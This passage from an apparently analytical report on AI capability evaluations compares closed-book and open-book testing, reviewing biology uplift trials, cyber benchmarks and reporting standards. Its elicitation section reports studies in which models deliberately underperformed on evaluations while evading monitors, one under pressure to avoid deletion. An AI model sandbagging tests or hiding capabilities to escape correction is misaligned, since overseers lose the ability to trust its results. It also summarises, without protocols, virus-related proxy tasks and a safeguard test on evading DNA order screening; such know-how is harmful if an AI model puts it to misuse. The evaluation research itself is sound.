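All of these tests involve written work or software. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether models help with physical laboratory work, run at Active Site, a research non-profit. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (77 people). Participants worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions.

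The tasks resembled steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used a low-risk virus. Participants received a goal for each task and access to an equipped laboratory, but no protocol and no instruction beyond safety training. They had to find a method and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before the researchers assigned them to groups, and the assessors did not know which group had produced a sample.

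The controls on AI use were stricter than in the written study. The researchers blocked AI tools, email and messaging on the participants' devices and on the network. Four people in the internet group still reported using AI occasionally, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions. The models were less well controlled, because participants received new ones as companies released them, including GPT-5 partway through the study.

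The success rates below combine the paper's main result with the figures in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
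| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Four people with models and five without succeeded at all three core tasks, the trial's main outcome. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is therefore some evidence against a very large effect but little against a moderate one.

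The other results suggest a modest benefit. After seeing the results, the researchers designed an analysis that pooled all the tasks, and it estimated that models raised success on a typical task 1.42-fold (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). People with models also successfully grew cells about six days sooner. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the gain in cell culture was significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.025), but not at the 0.5% level that *Principles and Guidelines* sets for new causal claims.

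More than half of the novices in the internet group learned to grow human cells without a teacher or a model, although experts often regard this as a skill people learn by watching someone else. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A reference set of only papers and protocols would leave out the resource these novices found most useful, and a trial based on it would underestimate what the documents-only group can do.

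### What the transcripts add

One reading of the trial is that written help matters little because hands-on skill is the real barrier. The DNA assembly task seemed to support this. In the original analysis, 56 people with models requested the correct materials, but only 12 of them succeeded in the laboratory.

Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, a policy research organisation. They read participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, of which the correct ones were only a part, and then used the wrong ones. The researchers therefore counted what people with models had used in their final attempt:

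- 60 people requested materials.
- 33 of them used the correct pieces of DNA.
- 29 of those also used a suitable method.
- 12 of those succeeded.

Of the 60 participants, 31 had a plan that could not have worked, however skilled they were. The success rate was 41% among the 29 with a workable plan, compared with 21% if all 56 had been ready to start the laboratory work. The models often gave wrong advice on choosing the DNA, which is a purely written problem. Hong and colleagues also noticed that models frequently produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

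The 41% is an upper estimate of these novices' hands-on ability, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge, because people who chose the right DNA may also have been more careful in the laboratory. With only 29 people, the 95% interval is also wide, from about 26% to 59%. If all 60 had received a correct plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That would be 32% of the group with models, compared with 18% of the internet group. Better plans could then have produced a clear benefit, although most people with a good plan would still have failed.

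The count covers only the group with models, so it doesn't show that wrong advice left people worse off. The internet group had about the same overall success rate and may have made just as many planning mistakes. Comparing the two groups at this stage would require the same count from the internet group's notebooks.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes and cope better with badly written prompts. This makes the 2025 trial a poor guide to the help a novice could get now. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 published findings about language models and found that 44% had largely disappeared in newer models and another 34% had weakened. Most of the findings that disappeared were failures of capability, and bad advice about DNA is that kind of failure. But better advice does not guarantee better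 laboratory work, so only a new trial can show how much difference it makes.

Researchers disagree about what such a trial should aim for. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a small pilot, argues that uplift studies should describe in detail how AI changes people's behaviour rather than pursue statistical power. The reanalysis supports the case for detailed description, since notebooks and transcripts revealed a cause of failure that couldn't be seen in the success rates. But a developer whose safety threshold depends on "meaningful" uplift also needs an estimate of its size, which description alone can't provide.

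Trials on this scale are slow and expensive. METR (2026), a post by one of the trial's senior authors, puts the cost at $1.9 million and notes that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The post proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the faster tests that developers run on each model. A repeat of the Active Site trial could add a third group with the internet and a correct written plan but no model. That group's success rate would show how well novices can do with good documents alone, and its failures would give a much better estimate of the hands-on barrier.

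## Using and reporting the scores in a risk decision

A developer's argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability needs to hold for attackers with documents as well as those without. The closed-book and open-book scores together show how far it holds. In the table, "low" and "high" mean below or above a level that the evaluator wrote down before the run. If no level is set in advance, a developer can call almost any score modest.

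| Closed-book | Open-book | What an inability argument may claim | What it may not claim | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The model cannot do these tasks reliably, even with these documents | That better software, more training or other documents would make no difference | Stronger elicitation, then a second reference set |
| Low | High | The model is a poor source for someone who has no documents | That it cannot help someone who has them | The retrieval condition, then a trial with people who hold the documents |
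| High | High | Nothing about this capability | That a small gap means a small risk | Harder tasks on unpublished material, then a trial |
| High | Lower | Nothing about this capability | That the lower score is the model's limit | An irrelevant document, shorter extracts and a count of refusals |

### Low scores with and without documents

Low scores both with and without the reference materials give the strongest support for an inability argument, but the number of tasks limits how strong that support can be. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives an example from cybersecurity, though it has no matched run without the supplied information. Meta gave four open-weight models detailed information about ten practice machines from Hack The Box, a site where people learn to break into computers. The information included the types of flaw present and the steps to complete. A model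 that failed a step received the correct output and went on to the next. The models completed between 41% and 54% of the steps on average, and none took over a machine.

Ten failures out of ten don't rule out a substantial success rate. A model that could take over 25% of machines like these would still fail on all ten about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). Few hazard tests have enough tasks to rule out low success rates. With 95% confidence, ruling out a rate above 5% takes 59 independent tasks without a success, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299.

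The models also had only two tools and 15 minutes per attempt, with ten attempts at each machine. Meta found that more time rarely helped, but it acknowledges that better tools might. It left out malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that the attacker is not an expert in developing language models. However, a novice can download a copy that an expert has fine-tuned.

### When documents turn failure into success

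If a model fails closed-book but succeeds with the document, the developer can still claim that the model is a poor source for a beginner who asks it questions and consults nothing else. The developer cannot extend that claim to anyone who can upload a file. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* fit this pattern.

The pattern is more worrying for application tasks than for extraction tasks. If the model succeeds at application tasks, the evaluator should find out whether it can locate the documents itself and how much it helps people who already have them.

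### High scores in both conditions

Once a model does well both with and without documents, the developer needs a different argument. It can argue that safeguards will stop misuse, that other obstacles remain, or that attackers already have something equally good. Each argument needs its own evidence.

GPT-6.2 Astra is close to this position in biology. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that an early version scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. Those scores exclude refused questions. SecureBio also ran ReproBAIT, in which an agent rebuilds a published biological AI tool from scientific papers. A version of the model without biological safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6%, depending on the task, and beat the published baseline in some cases. The two tests cover different skills, so comparing their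 scores does not measure an open-book gap, but both results are too high to support an inability argument about the skills tested.

The decision then depends on safeguards, which need separate checks. OpenAI rated the model High in biology and, according to the system card passage that Mowshowitz quotes, applied its strongest safeguards yet. With the external filters turned off, the early version that SecureBio tested refused only 2.1% of requests in a test on evading DNA order screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them.

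### When documents lower the score

The developer should base the decision on the higher of the two scores, with or without documents, because an attacker can leave out documents that make the model do worse. Even the higher score can be slightly too low, since an attacker could ask each question both ways. In the earlier paired example, the model answered 150 of 200 questions correctly with the document and 60 without it, but 155 in at least one of the two conditions. The attacker would still have to recognise which answer was right.

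The usual causes are long inputs, distractors and software faults. If the cause is instead refusals or circuit-breaking, the developer has evidence that a safeguard works, at least until someone removes it, and should report the result as evidence about the safeguard.

### Why failure with the gold document counts for more

A model that fails a task from memory may only be missing facts, which an attacker could supply. Failure with the gold document mostly rules out that explanation, so it is stronger evidence that the model can't do the task.

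Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has the skill to do a task once it has the facts. Suppose also that a model without the skill fails the test 95% of the time. A model with the skill often fails the recall version because it lacks the facts, but rarely fails when it has the document.

| The model failed this test | How often a model with the skill would fail it | Chance that the model has the skill after all |
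|---|---|---|
| Recall | 60% | 39% |
| Gold document | 10% | 10% |
| Gold document, with poor elicitation | 40% | 30% |

The last column divides the second column by the sum of the second column and 95%. Failing the recall test lowers the chance that the model is skilled from 50% to 39%, which would hardly justify a release. Failing with the gold document lowers it to 10%. But if poor software or a bad prompt makes skilled models fail 40% of the time even with the document, the test loses most of its advantage over the recall test.

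Elicitation therefore matters at least as much in an open-book test as in a recall test. OpenAI runs its capability assessments at maximum reasoning effort to get an upper bound, which is a sensible minimum. A model might also fail on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed Astra to evade their monitors, it could underperform in evaluations without detection. Reflection AI got a more reassuring result when it pressured Beam to hide advanced knowledge to avoid deletion, because a monitor detected the deliberate wrong answers with high accuracy. These tests created the motive artificially, so they don't show that either model underperforms in ordinary testing. They do mean that a transcript with no sign of deliberate failure is weaker evidence for some models than for others. Training the model on similar tasks is a useful further check, because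 a model that was holding back may improve suddenly.

The tasks also have to cover the capability that the claim is about. A model that cannot repair a faulty protocol may still be good at choosing suppliers or planning an experiment. The gold document has to be good too, because a model that fails with a paper might succeed with a page of notes from an expert. In the experiment by Ying and colleagues described earlier, a short list of concepts helped models more than the papers did.

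### Objections to open-book evidence

Many attackers will not have the gold document, so a high gold-document score is weak evidence of how often they would succeed. The score is still a rough upper bound for attackers who have to search, so a low score can support an inability argument. If the model fails even when given the right page, an attacker who has to find that page will probably do no better. When the score is high, evaluators have good reason to run the retrieval condition before drawing conclusions about risk.

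**Proxy tasks may not transfer to harmful ones.** This objection is harder to answer and also applies to closed-book tests. Meta tried to reduce the problem by starting from the hazard when designing its test. Experts chose 15 low-risk organisms that resemble dangerous ones and wrote 60 full-length protocols for working with them, including variants for different methods and conditions. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* draws 400 multiple-choice questions from these protocols, on predicting, correcting and completing procedures.

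The models ranked differently on those protocol questions than on WMDP biology. Qwen3-Coder came third of four models on WMDP, with 83.2%, but first on the protocol questions, with 51.0%. Some of the margins were small enough to be chance, but an evaluator still should not assume that one proxy can stand in for another. It helps to use several proxies, and to have a trusted body run a small private set of more sensitive tasks to see whether the scores move together. Neither step removes the doubt about whether a proxy reflects the harm, so a developer should state the claim about the proxy separately from the claim about the harm.

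An open-book score credits the model with the document's content, so it does not measure uplift. When evaluators use a low score to argue that a model lacks a capability, however, this error is on the cautious side, because the score overstates what the model itself contributed.

**Expert-level models will saturate both conditions.** Some already have. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working exploits. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it without production safeguards, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Harder tests still leave some room for improvement, and Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym. OpenAI was concerned that the model had seen the older vulnerabilities in training, so it built a new set of 20 that had become public between June and August 2026. OpenAI reports that the model found and used two previously undisclosed flaws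 in that test.

Harder and newer tasks can delay saturation, but the open-book gap in these subjects is becoming less useful for deciding whether to release the leading models. It remains most useful for smaller models and for models whose developers removed hazardous material from the training data, because a weak closed-book score may be the main argument for releasing them.

### What developers give their models

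Published tests differ widely in what the model has to work with. The table covers tests of OpenAI's recent models, Meta's Code World Model (CWM) and Reflection AI's Beam.

| Source | Test | What the model received |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, on GPT-6 Astra | ExploitBench and ExploitGym | Known software vulnerabilities |
| Turner, quoting the GPT-6.2 card | Simulated laboratory work | A well-equipped simulated facility, with resources it could use as support |
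| SecureBio, on GPT-6.2 Astra | ReproBAIT | Published scientific papers |
| *Code World Model Preparedness Report* | LitQA2, on biology papers | The question alone, then a search tool holding all the source papers |
| Same | Cybench, 40 hacking challenges | Two tools and no intermediate steps |
| Same | Ten Hack The Box machines | Two tools, details of the target, the types of flaw and the steps |
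| Reflection AI, on Beam | Four biology knowledge tests | The question alone, without tools or worked examples |
| Same | WMDP chemistry | A short task description, the question and four options |
| Same | Two agentic tasks on DNA sequences | Programming tools, and web search in one of them |
| Same | 50 hacking challenges | Standard security tools, and source code or binaries in some |

Meta's LitQA2 test comes closest to a matched comparison. Each question normally requires one particular paper. In the second version, a retrieval condition, the model had to write its own searches of a fixed library and combine what it found. Meta describes the improvement as dramatic. LitQA2 was the only LAB-Bench test on which any of the models reached the human expert baseline, and they did so only with the library. The library made the task easier by including the source paper for every question, but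 the result still shows that a closed-book score can be a poor guide to how a model performs with a search tool.

LitQA2, however, covers ordinary biology literature. Meta describes tool-enabled versions of only one other biology test, on DNA sequences, and the tools were software for analysing sequences. Meta's case for release rests on the finding that CWM performs at or below the level of three other open models. A reader who applies that finding to attackers with documents has to assume that documents help CWM no more than they help the other three.

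The same assumption matters more for Beam, whose chemistry test, WMDP, was zero-shot multiple choice (with no worked examples) and supplied no documents. Reflection AI concludes that Beam's chemical knowledge remains "at the level of general, publicly available science". But a user can paste in publicly available science, and testing Beam with a textbook would have helped to show whether it gains more or less from such material than its rivals do.

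Under Reflection AI's framework, a model's rating depends on whether it materially changes the threat compared with similar open models. Beam can therefore be rated "Limited" in biology even though it scored 61% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, where 31% is enough to beat the median expert. Beam's score was the highest of the 13 open models in the comparison, but four others were within one point. The rating describes relative risk, so "Limited" does not mean that Beam lacks knowledge or cannot help someone cause harm.

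Reflection AI also ran a small trial with human participants, which raises the same issue of what materials they had. Twenty people without a science background had five hours to write a laboratory plan involving a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, with no other resources. Nine people in the Beam group and eight in the Kimi group scored zero. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi, and most of that difference came from one Kimi user who scored 56.

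Reflection AI's trial is too small to support its conclusion that neither model offers material uplift to novices. One of the ten participants scored above zero, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. Nobody worked without a model, so the trial did not measure uplift directly. Participants also had no documents or search engine, which most attackers would have. Reflection AI acknowledges the small sample and treats the trial as one piece of evidence among several.

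Reflection AI acknowledges that it had not tuned the software around Beam for security work, and that better software could raise the model's cybersecurity score materially. It still judges the drop between medium and hard challenges too large for this to change the overall picture. That may be right, but rerunning the hard challenges with better software and a published description of each flaw would be more convincing.

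A different weakness of OpenAI's newer tests is that it is sometimes unclear what result would count as alarming. In the simulated laboratory test, Astra had to plan and carry out several weeks of work on three harmless organisms without further guidance. According to the passage Turner quotes, OpenAI does not yet have an indicative threshold for concerning uplift. The company is right to disclose this, but without a threshold the test cannot yet rule a capability in or out. The same is true of exploratory tests such as Bio-Probe.

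### What STREAM and the EU code ask for

The STREAM standard covers most of what a reader needs to interpret an open-book score, but its summary checklist has no separate line for reference materials. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to describe their elicitation techniques in sufficient detail. That description should include the documents supplied to the model. They also ask for results from alternative testing conditions, where a developer can report a closed-book run beside the open-book one. If a developer compares the model with people, the report should explain how the human test differed, including any difference in documents or search tools, and how the developer got a good performance from the participants.

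Under the standard, a report should also describe what findings would have disproved its conclusion, whether the developer specified them in advance, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements about the interpretation. When publishing the details would be dangerous, as it may be with a list of documents, the standard suggests giving them to an independent third party and including that party's statement in the report.

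STREAM measures how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is. A fully described closed-book test could score well and still be the wrong test for assessing an attacker who has reference materials. Reporting is also still incomplete. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared published reports with the standard and found that 16 of its 23 criteria were at least partly met by some report, and eight were fully met. The reports met a smaller share of the criteria for individual tests. For example, OpenAI's report on its o3 model at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to ProtocolQA.

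The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to elicit a model's capabilities as well as realistic misusers could, and to test it with software and tools equivalent to those it will have in its expected use. On a natural reading, a closed-book test alone is not enough for a model that people will use with file uploads and web search. It is harder to judge which documents a realistic misuser would have, and a developer has to defend that choice in its own report.

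### A reporting checklist with a completed entry

The left column lists what a report on an open-book test should include. The right column gives an example entry for Model K, tested on floor-varnish leaflets like the one used earlier. The model and all the figures are invented.

| What to report | Entry for Model K |
|---|---|
| The misuse question and the attacker | Can the model help a novice who already has the maker's leaflet adapt it to an unusual floor? |
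| Model, safeguards and elicitation | Version of 4 May, refusal training removed, maximum reasoning effort, five attempts per question, prompts tuned on separate leaflets |
| Reference set | 50 leaflets frozen on 2 March, pasted in as text. Four of six searchers found a typical leaflet within two hours. An outside reviewer holds the full set. |
| Tools | None in the main runs. In the retrieval run, a search engine over 2,000 leaflets. |
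| Tasks | 200 application and noticing questions, four per leaflet, plus 20 extraction questions scored separately as a control |
| Scores | No document 31%, irrelevant leaflet 28%, gold leaflet 74%, retrieval 55% |
| Open-book gap | 43 points (95% interval 34 to 52, allowing for shared leaflets) |
| Refusals and faults | No refusals. The model answered 19 of the 20 extraction questions correctly. One unreadable file, replaced and rerun in every condition. |
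| Human baseline | 50 novices with the same leaflets and no AI scored 58% (margin of error 5 points). They had two hours for four questions each. |
| Decision rule, fixed before the run | Claim inability only if the whole 95% interval for the gold-leaflet score is below 40% |
| Conclusion | The result does not support an inability claim for people who have the leaflet. The closed-book score does not change this. |
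| What remains unknown | How much the model adds for those people. A trial will compare novices who have the leaflet with novices who have the leaflet and the model. |
| Disagreements | One reviewer thought the leaflets were clearer than most technical documents, so the open-book score may be too high for harder material. |
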